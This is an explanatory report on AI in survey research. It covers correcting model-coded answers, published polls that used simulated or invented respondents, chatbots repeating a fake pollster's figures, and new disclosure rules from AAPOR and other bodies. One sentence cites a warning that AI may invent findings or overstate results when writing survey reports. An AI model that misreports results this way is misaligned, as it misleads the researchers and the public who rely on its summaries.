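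Small groups are the hardest to correct. In the earlier example of differential error, the model's estimates were 11.7% for graduates and 16.2% for people without degrees, although the true share was 10% in both groups. If the two groups are equally large, the overall estimate is about 4 points too high. Subtracting 4 points from both figures gives 7.7% and 12.2%, which leaves the false gap unchanged and moves the figure for graduates slightly further from the truth. Krsteski and colleagues also found that, on the calorie question, an overall correction reduced the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%.

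Correcting each group with its own human sample solves this problem but takes more human work. With 100 checked answers from each group and the best weights, the false gap would disappear on average, but the margin of error on the difference would be about 6 points either way. The correction is useless for very small groups. If the checked sample contains only ten Spanish answers, a single coding mistake changes the plain correction for Spanish speakers by 10 points.

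### Why one successful test is not enough

Many researchers compare a model's answers with people's on some questions, find a good match, and then use the model alone on new questions. Hullman and colleagues call this simpler plan "validate-then-simulate". It assumes that the model's error stays the same on the new questions, whereas a correction measures the error on the question that the researchers want to answer.

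Hullman and colleagues set out the conditions this must meet to be safe. The test must not include questions from the model's training data. Researchers often can't check this, because the companies behind the strongest models rarely publish what they trained them on. The model's errors must also be unrelated to what the researchers are studying. Otherwise the errors can cancel out in the average and still distort a comparison, as in the earlier example of Democrats and Republicans. To rule this out for a new question, researchers would need human answers to that question, which they could instead use to correct the model's output.

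A test can also miss errors if it covers only well-known effects, because it won't show whether the model produces effects that people don't. Hullman and colleagues cite a study by Cui and colleagues, who had language models repeat 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but depending on the model, they also showed significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none.

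A model that reproduces answers well on one topic may not do so on another, even within the same survey. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, had four models answer questions about AI in the role of participants in a European survey. For general attitudes to AI, several models largely reproduced which age and education groups were more positive. Attitudes to specific uses of AI at work were much harder to reproduce. A team that tested its model only on the general questions would not have discovered this problem.

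Researchers can generalise from a validation test to a defined list of questions if they choose the test questions from that list at random. For example, a team that has 50 questions but can afford to ask people only 10 of them could choose those 10 at random, compare the synthetic answers with the human ones, and estimate the model's average error across all 50. The team still could not tell which of the other 40 synthetic results were wrong.

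## Polls published with synthetic or fabricated respondents

Some published figures about public opinion come from openly labelled simulations, some come from simulations that their makers call polls, and some are simply made up. Verasight openly labelled its Senate forecasts as simulations, so readers could judge them as such. Other releases in 2026 made this harder or impossible.

### The maternal-health poll that Aaru simulated

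On 19 March 2026, Heartland Forward, a nonprofit think tank in Arkansas, launched a campaign to halve the US maternal mortality rate within five years. To show public support, it published research by the simulation company Aaru. Heartland Forward's press release, *New National Research Finds Americans Ready to Act on Maternal Health* (2026), opens with the statement that "Americans are united on maternal health" and reports that 88% of them see maternal mortality as a serious problem.

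Heartland Forward disclosed the method on the day of release, but only in a note at the end, where it wrote that Aaru had used "a large-scale simulation-based polling methodology surveying general-population adults". Many readers would take this to mean a large survey.

The summary of results, Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), is slightly clearer. A box at the end explains that Aaru simulates thousands of individuals "built from real demographic and behavioral data". But the summary never uses the term "AI", and it omits the name of the model, the exact number of simulated people and the wording of the questions. Heartland Forward also wrote that Aaru's approach, unlike traditional polling, is not subject to bias. However, tests of other systems have repeatedly found bias.

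The summary calls the simulated people "respondents" throughout, and reports that nearly 60% of them had experienced complications during pregnancy or childbirth, or were close to someone who had. Simulated people have no pregnancies or relatives, so this figure can only estimate what real people would report. The press release presented it as what "Americans report".

Axios covered the launch the same day. According to Silver Bulletin, it reported that most people trust their own doctors and nurses, but did not mention that these "people" were language models. The amended article, *Olivia Walton* (2026), now describes Aaru as "an AI simulation research firm", and an undated editor's note acknowledges the addition. However, the sentence still refers to "a majority of people", so readers could assume that Aaru had interviewed them.

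That majority was also very small. In Heartland Forward's summary, 52.6% trust physicians and 52.1% trust nurses, so an error of 3 points could remove both majorities. Verasight's simulated answers on subjects such as health care were off by far more than that on average. Aaru's system may be more accurate, but neither document gives figures to show this.

Amending one article does not correct others that use the same press release. On 31 March, a local Axios edition repeated the 88% figure in *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality* (2026), again without mentioning the simulation.

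The simulation's broad conclusion may still be right. In July, the same project released a KAConsulting poll of 1,001 registered voters. According to Femtech Insider's *Poll finds broad bipartisan support for maternal healthcare*, at least 80% of respondents supported 13 of the 15 policies tested. Aaru's simulation had put support for three policies at 76% to 79%. But nobody can properly compare the two sets of results without Aaru's question wording.

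### A sample topped up with AI agents

In late March 2026, a small American pollster called the Public Sentiment Institute released a poll that combined 373 real respondents with 114 AI agents, which made up 23% of the sample. (FiftyPlusOne dates the poll to Monday 21 March, but that day was a Saturday.) The usual margin of error for 373 people is about 5.1 points. Counting the agents as people would misleadingly reduce it to 4.4 points. Silver Bulletin reports that even Ben Warner of Electric Twin did not consider this approach particularly defensible.

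The institute described the mix in its methodology statement, which FiftyPlusOne reproduced when it announced that it would exclude synthetic polls. FiftyPlusOne adopted the policy in response to this release and the Aaru one, arguing that a poll has to ask people what they think. Silver Bulletin also left the poll out, but it already excluded all polls from the institute, which it classes as an amateur firm.

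In August, the institute admitted that it had changed the answers of some real respondents in a poll of Florida's primary for governor. This was a more serious problem, and it had nothing to do with AI. Jay Collins was polling in the twenties, which the institute thought was too high, so it reassigned some of his supporters to James Fishback. FiftyPlusOne found that Fishback's campaign had paid the institute $1,575 in June and that the institute had not named a sponsor in the two Florida polls it released that month. Collins finished in the mid-20s and Fishback got 10%, according to Strength In Numbers (2026), so the original answers had been about right for Collins. FiftyPlusOne permanently banned the institute and removed all its polls.

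### Median Strategies

Also in August, a previously unknown organisation called Median Strategies posted polls of three races online. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) reports that one showed Francesca Hong leading David Crowley by 23 points in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, which Crowley won by half a point. Another showed the mayor of Los Angeles, Karen Bass, leading by nearly 12 points, and the third had Nevada's governor ahead by five.

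Median supplied the details that readers expect from a real poll. According to The Daily Beast's *Polling Firm Reveals Bonkers Reason for Shutdown*, it claimed to have surveyed 560 Los Angeles voters between 30 July and 5 August, with a margin of error of 4.1 points. That margin is what the standard formula gives for 560 people, but the poll had no respondents.

Bass shared the poll as evidence that her campaign was "gaining momentum", and the California Post covered it. In *What to know about the fake election poll numbers shared and retracted* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026), the Associated Press also reports that the price of a betting-market contract on a Bass victory rose slightly, from about 63 to 65 cents. After a Los Angeles Times reporter began asking questions, Median admitted to the newspaper on 17 August that the results were fake. It called the project a "short-term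 social experiment" in how unverified polls spread.

Median's creator, a 21-year-old graduate, later told The Guardian that he had built the website with AI and had worked alone, according to Mediaite's *21-Year-Old Reveals Himself as Author of Widely Reported Fake Election Polls*. There is no evidence that a language model also produced the figures. Axios described the case as part of an "AI-enabled flood" of synthetic and fabricated content, but did not report that AI had generated the figures.

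People were fabricating polls long before language models existed. In 2010, the website Daily Kos said that polling by its contractor, Research 2000, was fraudulent. According to a blog post from the University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies, Research 2000 issued complete press releases, with results, a methodology section and a sample questionnaire. Strength In Numbers notes that AI tools now make it trivial to fabricate such paperwork, along with detailed tables of results.

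The New York Times, RealClearPolitics and FiftyPlusOne all kept Median's polls out of their databases. The Times and FiftyPlusOne had asked for missing information, such as who ran the firm, and received no reply. Mary Radcliffe, FiftyPlusOne's head of research, told the Associated Press that her screening was not infallible, because Median could have come up with plausible answers. Another fake pollster had already come up with plausible answers by then.

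### Wedgewood Polls

Wedgewood Polls appeared in June 2026 and published polls of closely watched races over the next four months. *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates* (Greene, 2026) reports that The New York Times cited about 15 of them. The Times had vetted the firm first. *'It's Misinformation'* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that Wedgewood had answered questions about who its pollsters were, how it was funded, and how it drew and weighted its samples. FiftyPlusOne had also asked who was behind the firm and confirmed that one of the two people named had worked in polling before.

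In October, FiftyPlusOne received a tip backed by evidence and asked Wedgewood for the raw data from its latest poll, on the Senate race in Mississippi. Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026) describe how they tested the data in *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data*. Wedgewood said it had used Pollfish, a platform that recruits survey respondents online. FiftyPlusOne paid Pollfish $900 for 600 interviews about the same race to see what real data from the platform looked like.

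In the real file, about half of the respondent IDs began with a hyphen, and the interviews' transaction numbers rose almost exactly in step with submission time. Pollfish confirmed that both patterns were normal, and another pollster's data showed them too, but Wedgewood's numbers did not match these patterns.

Wedgewood's sample was also unusually close to the population before weighting. Pollsters measure this with the design effect, the factor by which weighting increases the variance of the results. Wedgewood's poll had a design effect of 1.18, compared with 2.4 for validated voters in the 2024 Cooperative Election Study. A low design effect proves nothing by itself. Synthetic respondents drawn from census records would also produce a low design effect, because their makers choose the mix of people. The identification numbers are better evidence because they show whether the platform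 recorded any interviews.

FiftyPlusOne sent Wedgewood its findings on 20 October and asked for comment. Wedgewood instead posted a statement admitting that it had fabricated almost all its data, which it called an "experimental project". It maintained that one crowdfunded poll in Nebraska was real. Talking Points Memo's *New Entrant Pollster Was Publishing All Fake Polls* points out that Wedgewood had a reason to defend that poll, because raising money for a fake poll could be a crime. There is no evidence that Wedgewood used a language model to produce its figures.

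The Times, FiftyPlusOne and Silver Bulletin removed Wedgewood's polls, but some of the polls had been public for months. Mallory McMorrow, a candidate in Michigan who dropped out before the Democratic primary, said that her fundraising "dried up" after a Wedgewood poll in late June put her support in single digits. Nobody can establish how much of that decline the poll caused. Talking Points Memo reported that Wedgewood's Mississippi poll seemed to be the only poll of any kind there since August, which would mean there was no recent real poll to compare it with.

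### False figures in chatbot answers

Chatbots also repeated Wedgewood's figures. Between 24 July and 20 October, the group Innovating for the Public Good collected 151,872 answers from seven AI and search services to common voter questions about 63 competitive races. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that 869 of these answers, or about 0.6%, quoted a Wedgewood poll. They covered 15 of the races.

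| Service | Answers quoting a Wedgewood poll |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 298 |
| ChatGPT | 258 |
| Claude | 147 |
| Perplexity | 79 |
| Google Search | 41 |
| Google AI Mode | 33 |
| Gemini | 13 |

None of the answers cited Wedgewood's own website. Most of them cited poll aggregators, including 270toWin in 481 cases and FiftyPlusOne in 97. Of 122 answers about races in Georgia, 34 presented the Wedgewood poll as the latest survey, and none of those the group reviewed questioned the pollster.

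The data end on the day of Wedgewood's admission, and professional aggregators had trusted the same polls until then, so the chatbots were not repeating a known fraud. The data also end too early to measure how quickly the figures disappeared from chatbot answers once the aggregators had removed them. Decision Desk HQ alone, which 144 of the answers cited, took down 17 Wedgewood polls.

### What disclosure could have prevented

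After Median's admission, AAPOR (2026) condemned the fabrication and stressed that "No individuals responded to survey questions." That was also true of Aaru's research, but Aaru's figures were predictions made by a method, whereas Median used no method to produce its figures. Heartland Forward named Aaru's method, though obscurely, and researchers could test such predictions against human answers.

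| Release | Source of the answers | Type | What disclosure could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaru for Heartland Forward | Simulated people | Synthetic data described as a poll | Shown journalists at once that the figures were simulated |
| Public Sentiment Institute, March | 373 people and 114 AI agents | Partly synthetic data described as a poll | Given readers the result for the 373 people alone |
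| Public Sentiment Institute, Florida | Real people, with some answers changed | Fabrication | Revealed the campaign's payment, if the institute had been honest |
| Median Strategies | Invented | Fabrication | Given aggregators a reason to reject the polls |
| Wedgewood Polls | Invented, except perhaps in Nebraska | Fabrication | Little without independent checks |

A rule that only required disclosure somewhere in the release would not have helped in the Aaru case, because Heartland Forward had already met it. A rule about wording and placement could have helped. If the press release had begun "In a simulation of American adults", Axios would probably have noticed before publication that the respondents were simulated. In June, three months after the release, AAPOR amended its code to restrict the use of the word "poll" for simulated data.

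Requests for information protected the aggregators from Median's polls, but not everyone else. Someone who invents a poll can invent a methodology statement just as easily. Each Median poll came with a methodology and a detailed analysis, according to Washington Examiner's *Fake polling firm says it published misleading report showing large lead*, and these were enough for Bass's campaign.

Wedgewood went further and gave false answers to direct questions, so a longer disclosure form would only have produced more false answers. It was exposed by a data file that FiftyPlusOne could compare with real data from the survey platform. Aggregators could routinely ask new pollsters to let the platform confirm that the interviews took place. This would also catch a pollster who presented answers generated by a language model as interviews.

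## What disclosure rules now require

In June 2026, AAPOR amended its ethics code to cover AI, after its members voted between 6 and 26 May on a text that the Executive Council had approved unanimously, according to AAPOR's *Your Vote Matters* (2026). AAPOR used to review the code every five years but will now do so more often, because the role of AI in survey research is changing so quickly, according to its summary of the changes (AAPOR, 2026).

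### The AAPOR code

The amended code reserves words such as "respondent", "poll" and "survey" for research with people. A company can still publish a simulation of public opinion, but must call it something else and identify the cases as AI-generated.

Most of the new text concerns disclosure. When researchers release results, to the public or to a client, they must state whether they used a probability sample (in which everyone on a list had a known chance of selection), a non-probability sample (such as volunteers from a website), an AI-generated sample, or a combination. If they combined people with AI-generated cases, they must say so clearly and give the number of human responses from each source. A team with 900 human respondents and 100 synthetic ones must therefore report the 900, not just a sample size of 1,000.

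Other requirements depend on how the researchers used AI.

| Use of AI | What researchers must disclose with the results |
|---|---|
| Interviewing people | The questions and the instructions given to the chatbot |
| Generating answers | How they generated the answers |
| Filling in missing answers | That they filled them in |
| Coding open-ended answers | Whether people, software or AI did the coding, the name of any software or AI platform, and its "parameters or decision rules" |
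| Any data collection or processing | The task, how people checked the output or process, and the limitations of the AI tools |

If researchers don't know what an AI tool did or whether anyone checked it, they must say so. They can also comply with the disclosure rules by stating that nobody checked the output, but another part of the code requires them to take all reasonable steps to make their results valid and reliable.

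AAPOR does not define "parameters or decision rules". For the AI survey, the decision rules would presumably be the codebook and any instructions for ambiguous answers, and the parameters could include the temperature setting. AAPOR's code requires researchers to disclose a chatbot's interviewing instructions, but it does not mention the prompt for a model that codes answers. Naming the platform also does not identify the model's version, and a change of version can alter the codes assigned to answers.

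The code also treats human and AI coders differently. Researchers who use human coders to analyse content must report how many there were, whether they calculated agreement between the coders, and the result. The code requires no equivalent figure for AI. Two students who code the worry question and agree with a kappa of 0.60 would have to publish that number, while a team whose model agrees with a person at 0.66 could simply report that a researcher checked 200 of the answers, without giving the figure.

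Researchers must make all this information easy to find, without sending readers through several documents or links. They must provide further details within 30 days of a request, including a description of the machine learning behind any automated coding and the number of respondents in each reported group. AAPOR also expects its members to share their datasets on request, with identifying details removed, though they may wait up to a year after publication.

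Organisations can publicly commit to disclosure by joining AAPOR's Transparency Initiative, which started in October 2014. Membership does not imply that an organisation's methods are good, as Surf Wiki notes. The initiative's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* now contains the same 12 items as the amended code, including the one on AI.

### Whom the code binds and how complaints work

All AAPOR members sign the code, according to AAPOR's *Who We Are*. The association also expects other survey researchers to follow it, though it is a professional pledge and not a law. Members who work for a client must explain the disclosure standards to that client. If the client then misrepresents the results in public, the member must correct the error in a forum as similar as possible to the original. For example, a member would have to issue a correction if a client publicly described a simulation as a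 survey.

Anyone can complain about a possible violation, and the complaint can name people and companies outside AAPOR. AAPOR's *Schedule of Procedures for Code Violations*, as revised in May 2009, sets out the process:

1. The complainant submits a signed form with the alleged violation, the relevant part of the code and the available evidence. AAPOR keeps it confidential.
2. Within 45 days, the chair of the Standards Committee and a colleague decide whether AAPOR should act.
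3. If the complaint is about missing information, the chair can ask the researcher for it, and may recommend no further action if the researcher provides it.
4. For a full investigation, the chair appoints three to five members, with the approval of AAPOR's Council. If the researcher doesn't respond, they use the evidence they have.
5. The Council votes on their report. A researcher whom it does not clear can request a hearing.

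The Council can censure members publicly or privately, suspend them, or expel them. The strongest penalty listed for non-members is public censure. The time limits add up to about six months, not counting waits for Council meetings, so a ruling on a poll released in October would normally come after a November election.

AAPOR enforced disclosure in an earlier case, reported in Research Live's *AAPOR calls out Strategic Vision over poll disclosure*. For more than a year, it asked the polling company Strategic Vision for details such as its sponsors and response rates, and received no reply. AAPOR then filed a complaint, received incomplete information and found the company in violation. The chair of the Standards Committee stressed that the investigation had not addressed the quality or accuracy of the polls, so the finding does not show whether the company's figures were wrong.

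### The task force's two tiers

The AAPOR task force on AI divided its checklist into required and enhanced disclosures. AAPOR (2026) released the task force's report on 8 May, during the vote on the code. The task force had submitted the required disclosures as amendments, so the vote made them part of the code. The enhanced disclosures remain voluntary.

Researchers must disclose their use of AI when it interviews people, generates answers, or cleans, codes or models the data. They must describe the AI's task in plain language, explain whether and how people checked its work, give the number of human respondents and label any synthetic data. They generally do not have to disclose that AI helped draft the questions or write the report.

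They also do not have to report the number of synthetic respondents. Rothschild and colleagues advise against reporting it, because it depends on technical details such as how the software groups and repeats its requests, and is a poor guide to the quality of the data. Yet their own sample statement for a simulation begins by describing the results as based on 500 synthetic responses. It also includes a warning that researchers cannot calculate a margin of error from such responses.

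The code is stricter than the task force's required tier in at least one respect, because it requires a team to name the AI platform that coded its survey answers. The task force's sample statement for AI coding omits the name and refers readers to a linked document for more detail.

The enhanced disclosures are intended for studies that other researchers may want to reproduce.

| Enhanced disclosure | Why it matters for the AI survey |
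|---|---|
| Method of access, such as a chat website, a survey platform or a direct connection from the researchers' own software | A website or platform may add instructions that the researchers can't see |
| Dates of use | The provider may have updated the model since |
| Whether the system remembers earlier exchanges | One person's answer could affect the code for the next |
| Known biases | The model may overuse some categories |
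| Reason for choosing the model | Another model might have given a different result |
| Model name, version and type (open or proprietary) | Versions differ, and outsiders can examine open models more closely |
| Any fine-tuning, and the data used for it | Extra training can change how the model classifies answers |
| Any documents that the system consults | Their content can influence the codes |
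| Settings, such as temperature and number of runs | They affect how much the output varies |
| Prompts, system-wide instructions and computer code | Other researchers need them to repeat the procedure |

Researchers who use an AI interviewer should also state whether they can release the transcripts. Rothschild and colleagues prefer exact prompts but accept a general description when researchers can't share the wording. They recommend keeping these records throughout the project, since some details are hard to recover afterwards. If the researchers coded the worry question through a chat website in July and write their report in December, they may no longer be able to find out which model version they used.

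### When a vendor withholds details

Many researchers use AI through a survey platform that does not reveal which model it runs. They should report what they know, state what they don't know and why, and link to any vendor documentation. They can skip the checklist's questions about the model and its prompts if the vendor doesn't disclose those details.

For the AI survey, such a disclosure might read: "The survey platform coded the answers with a built-in AI tool. The company does not disclose the model or its version, so the research team does not know whether either changed during the project." The code would also require the platform's name, along with its parameters or decision rules, which the researchers may not know.

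Even if a vendor won't name its model, researchers can test the output by hand-coding 200 answers and comparing the results with the platform's codes. Readers learn more about the accuracy of the job-loss figure from this comparison than they would from the model's name, although it doesn't help anyone reproduce the coding.

The task force has no power over vendors, but it asks them to publish the name, version and type of each model they use, and to state whether they train it on respondents' data. Ideally, researchers could download these details from the platform with their survey data. Rothschild and colleagues also advise researchers choosing a platform to consider the vendor's openness as well as its price and convenience.

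### Rules from other bodies

Researchers outside the United States, and those who work for companies, may have to follow other rules. ICC/ESOMAR (2025) is a joint code from the International Chamber of Commerce and ESOMAR, a worldwide association for the research industry. The Market Research Society, a British professional body, has issued *Guidance on Using AI and Related Technologies* (2023). This second edition has a 2023 copyright date but discusses events of early 2025. ISO 20252, an international standard for research agencies, gained requirements on AI in 2026, according to Research Live's *AI, automation and data quality additions to ISO 20252*. The British Polling Council also has an *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure* for British polling companies.

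| Rules | Date | Who must follow them | Main requirements on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAPOR code | June 2026 | AAPOR members | Disclose the task, the human oversight and the number of human responses |
| ICC/ESOMAR code | 2025 | Members of ESOMAR and of associations that adopt the code | Tell clients about AI use, and tell the public if AI played a "significant role" |
| MRS guidance | About early 2025 | MRS members and partner companies | Tell clients which results came from AI, and keep records that others can audit |
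| ISO 20252 | September 2026 | Agencies certified to the standard | Have policies on AI and automation, and monitor their use |
| British Polling Council rules | As of April 2025 | Member companies | None specific to AI |

The ICC/ESOMAR code requires researchers to tell clients more about their use of AI than they tell the public. They must tell a client whenever they will use AI to compile, analyse, report or interpret data, and state the extent of human oversight. This includes using AI to help write the report, which AAPOR generally exempts. For published findings, disclosure is compulsory only if AI played a "significant role", a term the code doesn't define. If a model coded the answers to one of 40 questions, a researcher could argue that its role was minor, even if the headline came from that question. AAPOR's rule on data processing has no such threshold.

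The ICC/ESOMAR code defines an individual as a human being and requires researchers to tell clients about synthetic data, but it does not restrict the words "poll" and "survey" as AAPOR does. Clients as well as researchers must ensure that published results are not misleading and that the public can easily understand the information about the method. Correcting a breach does not excuse it under the code, whereas AAPOR may drop a complaint about missing information once the researcher supplies it.

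MRS has the most detailed rules on record-keeping. Researchers who create data with AI must record the prompts, the source of any training data and the steps they took to reduce bias and errors. They also need the client's consent. If they mix synthetic and human data, each synthetic element in the file should be identifiable, so that an analyst could, for example, remove 100 synthetic respondents from a sample of 1,000 and recalculate the results. But the rules don't require researchers to publish the prompts. MRS's main code dates from 2023. The society plans to consult members on a revision in late 2026 or early 2027, according to its *Research Policy & Standards Webinar* (2026).

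Unlike the other rules, ISO 20252 has outside auditors who check whether agencies meet it. One is the Certification Institute for Research Quality (CIRQ), a subsidiary of the Insights Association, a trade body (*CIRQ Welcomes Newly Revised ISO 20252:2026 Standard*). More than 400 agencies worldwide hold a certificate, according to Research Live. However, an audit of an agency's procedures doesn't replace a public statement about a particular survey. DIN, the German standards body, sells the standard from €257.60 (DIN, 2026), so few people who see a poll in the news will know what a certificate covers.

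The British Polling Council's rules did not mention AI as of April 2025, but they would still expose some problems. Members must report how they obtained their interviews, which a company with no interviews could not do honestly. They must also publish full tables or provide them on request within two working days. For polls of voting intentions, members must state any changes in method since their previous poll. With a similar rule for AI coding, readers would know when the researchers had switched to a new model.

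The task force urges academic journals to require the enhanced disclosures, and notes that journals, ethics boards and privacy laws may have further requirements. An author who meets the AAPOR code may therefore still have to provide prompts and computer code to a journal. The European Commission has also issued guidelines on generative AI in research, which it updated on 8 May 2026, according to era.gv.at (2026). They adapt principles such as accountability and transparency to the use of AI, but are not specific to surveys.

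### Telling the people who take part

Some rules also require researchers to tell respondents about their use of AI. Under the ICC/ESOMAR code, researchers must tell people at the start if a synthetic persona will collect their data. MRS requires researchers to tell participants in advance when AI will process their personal data in a way they might not expect, and to explain the consequences for them.

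The task force's advice on this subject is voluntary. For routine, low-risk uses, the task force suggests a brief note in the consent form. For higher-risk uses, such as AI interviewing, it suggests a separate section, with a chance to opt out where possible. The researchers running the AI survey could tell respondents, "We will use AI software to help sort your written answers, and a researcher will check some of them." If the software belongs to an outside company, they should add whether that company will keep the answers or train its models on them.

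### A model statement for the AI survey

The following statement covers the AI-related parts of the AAPOR code for the example survey. The model and its maker are invented. The rest of the methodology section would give the usual details, such as the sponsor, recruitment, question wording, dates and weighting.

> These results are based on answers from 1,000 adults and include no AI-generated answers. The research team used Orrin, a language model from Orrin Labs, to sort answers to the question "What worries you most about AI?" into 15 categories. Orrin followed the codebook printed below and chose one category for each answer. A researcher coded 200 randomly selected answers without seeing Orrin's codes, and the team used the differences to correct the published percentages. AI coding can misread short, ambiguous or sarcastic answers, and the correction may not remove errors in the results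 for small groups.

If the researchers had simulated the 1,000 adults instead, the statement could begin: "These results come from an AI simulation of American adults. No people answered the questions." It would then explain how the team generated and checked the answers.

To meet the enhanced standard, the researchers could add:

> The team used version 4.1 of Orrin, a proprietary model, on 2 July 2026 through a direct connection to the company's servers. They chose Orrin because it had agreed most closely with human coders in a pilot survey. They sent each answer separately, and the model kept no memory of earlier ones. Orrin coded each answer once, at a temperature of 0. The team did not fine-tune the model or give it access to other documents. The appendix contains the full prompt, the system-wide instructions and the computer code. Orrin tends to overuse the job-loss category. Among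 the 200 checked answers, it put 35% in this category, while the researcher put 30% there. The two codings matched on 85% of the answers (kappa 0.66). Among the other 800 answers, Orrin put 37% under job loss. The corrected estimate is 31%, with a margin of error of plus or minus 5 points, before any allowance for weighting.

The second paragraph of the addition goes further than the rules, because neither the code nor the checklist requires an agreement figure for AI coding. The enhanced tier of disclosure does include known biases, which would include the overuse of the job-loss category.

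With these error rates, the best weight in the earlier formula is about 0.51, so the corrected estimate is 30 + 0.51 × (37 − 35), or 31%. Its margin of error is wider than the 3 points for a fully hand-coded survey because it depends heavily on the 200 checked answers. Without the correction, the headline figure would have been 37%. Readers of the minimum statement would know that the researchers had corrected the figure, but not that the correction had lowered it by 6 points.

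## How much disclosure is enough

The case for disclosing AI use rests on three premises. People who use a survey result need to judge how far wrong it may be. AI can add errors that the published result does not show. And only the researchers know where they used AI and how they checked its output.

Journalists, poll aggregators and other researchers read methodology sections, and they decide which results reach everyone else. This supports the first premise, even though few people who see the 31% for job loss will ever open a methodology section. Pew Research Center notes that people outside the polling industry can find it hard to know which polls to trust. Verasight's *Fewer than a third of Americans trust public polling* (2026) suggests that many have stopped trying. Of 1,000 US adults, 29% trusted public polls, 33% were neutral and 33% distrusted them, a general distrust that hurts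 careful pollsters as much as careless ones.

Disclosing only that AI was used doesn't help readers much if they need to judge error. From "AI coded the open-ended answers", they can tell that the job-loss figure could be wrong, but not whether it is likely to be off by 1 point or by 6. To help readers judge the likely error, the researchers have to report the result of a check or say that nobody did one.

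The second premise is true of both AI and people. Rothschild and colleagues argue that readers know roughly what to expect from trained call-centre staff, whereas AI systems can fail in many more ways, some of them unfamiliar. This is convincing for interviewing but less so for coding. Few readers know how often two students disagree about an ambiguous answer, and the best models in Hudde and Taflinger's test did better than the students. The premise is therefore also a reason to ask for accuracy figures for human coders. The main reason to ask for more disclosure about AI is that a provider can change a model between two surveys without the researchers noticing.

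The third premise is slightly wrong, because the researchers may not know where AI was used. Rothschild and colleagues point out that survey platforms may use it in the background, for example to flag low-quality responses. Suppose a platform removes 60 of 1,060 respondents as suspected bots and delivers a file of the remaining 1,000. If the filter tends to mistake short, ungrammatical answers for machine output, the survey has lost some of its least educated respondents, and the researchers can't see this in the file. But they can ask the platform about its filters, and they are much more likely than their readers to get an answer.

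### Questions and reports that a model helped to write

The AAPOR task force generally exempts two common uses of AI from disclosure: drafting questions and writing up results. Rothschild and colleagues reason that readers can evaluate the finished questionnaire or report, so they have less need to know how it was produced. The AAPOR code makes this easier by requiring researchers to publish the exact wording behind their results, along with any earlier material that might have influenced the answers.

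The task force's view is right for many faults. For example, readers can see what is wrong with the earlier question about protecting children from harmful chatbots, whether a person or an AI tool wrote it.

But the published wording doesn't show what the researchers rejected. Suppose a model drafts 50 statements about AI regulation, and screening software keeps eight. If the researchers have explained what the scale should cover, a reader can notice that none of the eight mentions police use of AI, but can't tell whether the model never wrote such an item or the software removed them all. In Brooks's test, the software sometimes removed every item for part of a personality trait. The wording also doesn't show whether the researchers pretested the questions, for example by asking a few people what they took "safety test" to mean.

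Readers can't tell from an AI-written summary what the model left out, such as a large group of respondents with no worries about AI. Rothschild and colleagues themselves warn that AI may invent findings or overstate results when writing reports. To catch these problems, readers need full tables of results to compare with the text. The same tables would let them check a human author's report just as well.

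Two good arguments support the exemption. First, researchers have never had to explain how people write questions. A human author may copy an item from an old survey or write one in five minutes, and the code does not require them to disclose either. Second, AI drafting is now so common that a label would appear on most surveys and give readers little information.

When researchers draft most questionnaires with AI, a label disclosing this gives readers little information about the risk of serious faults. Suppose researchers use AI to draft 90% of questionnaires, and 20% of these have a serious fault, compared with 15% of the rest. Before seeing any label, a reader should estimate a 19.5% chance that a questionnaire has a serious fault (0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 15%). A label disclosing AI use raises that estimate only to 20%. Now suppose that researchers pretest half of all questionnaires on people,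 and that serious faults remain in 10% of these and 29% of the others. The average is still 19.5%, but a reader who learns whether a questionnaire was pretested can revise the estimate to 10% or 29%.

These numbers support a different rule: researchers should disclose how they tested their questions, whoever wrote them. The AAPOR code has no item on pretesting. A statement could be as short as this: "Twelve adults, five of whom did not go to college, answered the draft questions and explained what they took each one to mean. The team then rewrote two questions." For a scale, researchers could add how many items covered each part of the construct before and after selection. If only simulated respondents tried the questions, researchers should say so. The current rules are unclear on this case, because the task force requires disclosure when AI simulates the target population but not when it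 helps to develop the questionnaire.

A rule on testing would also have problems. Pollsters who ask about last night's news have no time for twelve test interviews. Reporting "no pretest" would make a question that has worked well for decades look unreliable, so researchers should be able to cite earlier surveys instead. Some would use a stock phrase about "rigorous testing", though this is harder if they must report how many people they tested and what they changed. Still, the rule would give readers more useful information than a label about AI and encourage researchers to do the testing.

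The case for a label is stronger when nobody reviewed the questions, because the exemption assumes that an expert reads a draft before respondents see it. Rothschild and colleagues describe an automated workflow, still rare, in which a system writes follow-up questions, tests them on synthetic respondents and puts them to people over several rounds. The researcher receives only a final dataset and a summary. Because AI conducts the interviews, the researcher has to disclose its use anyway, but should also tell readers that no person approved the questions.

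### Burden, secrecy and dishonest firms

Rothschild and colleagues say that a few sentences are enough to meet the minimum for disclosure, and that an online form AAPOR is developing should take only a few minutes if the researchers have kept records. The basic model statement for the AI survey has about 100 words. Checking 200 codes by hand takes longer, perhaps an hour or two, but it is the most informative part of the disclosure. Researchers who object that disclosure takes too much time have a stronger case against the long enhanced list, but that list is voluntary.

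Vendors may regard their models and prompts as trade secrets. The AAPOR code allows for details that researchers don't know, which protects honest researchers who can't get an answer from a vendor, but also those who never ask. Having researchers state whether they asked would be a simple improvement. Vendors could also publish error rates while keeping their prompts secret.

A disclosure can also reassure readers too much. AAPOR doesn't certify competence, so its members are not allowed to cite their adherence to its code as evidence of competence, but readers may make that connection themselves. Vague statements are the most likely to mislead. In one of the task force's sample statements, researchers "reviewed model specifications and output distributions for quality assurance", which could mean a week of work or a brief look at a chart. Another sample is more specific: reviewers fully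 checked about 10% of the interviews, chosen at random, including the recordings, transcripts and codes. But neither statement includes the number of errors found. "A researcher checked 200 codes and disagreed with 30 of them" is shorter than either, and few people would mistake it for a guarantee of quality.

Most researchers who fail to mention AI are probably hurried rather than dishonest, and a disclosure rule reminds them. Dishonest firms, such as Wedgewood Polls, will ignore any rule, which is a good reason to check data as well. A clear rule still makes deception easier to punish. FiftyPlusOne has publicly banned synthetic polls, so a pollster who submits one as an ordinary survey can't later claim a misunderstanding.

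Honest firms might still lose out if disclosure makes people trust them less than competitors who stay silent.

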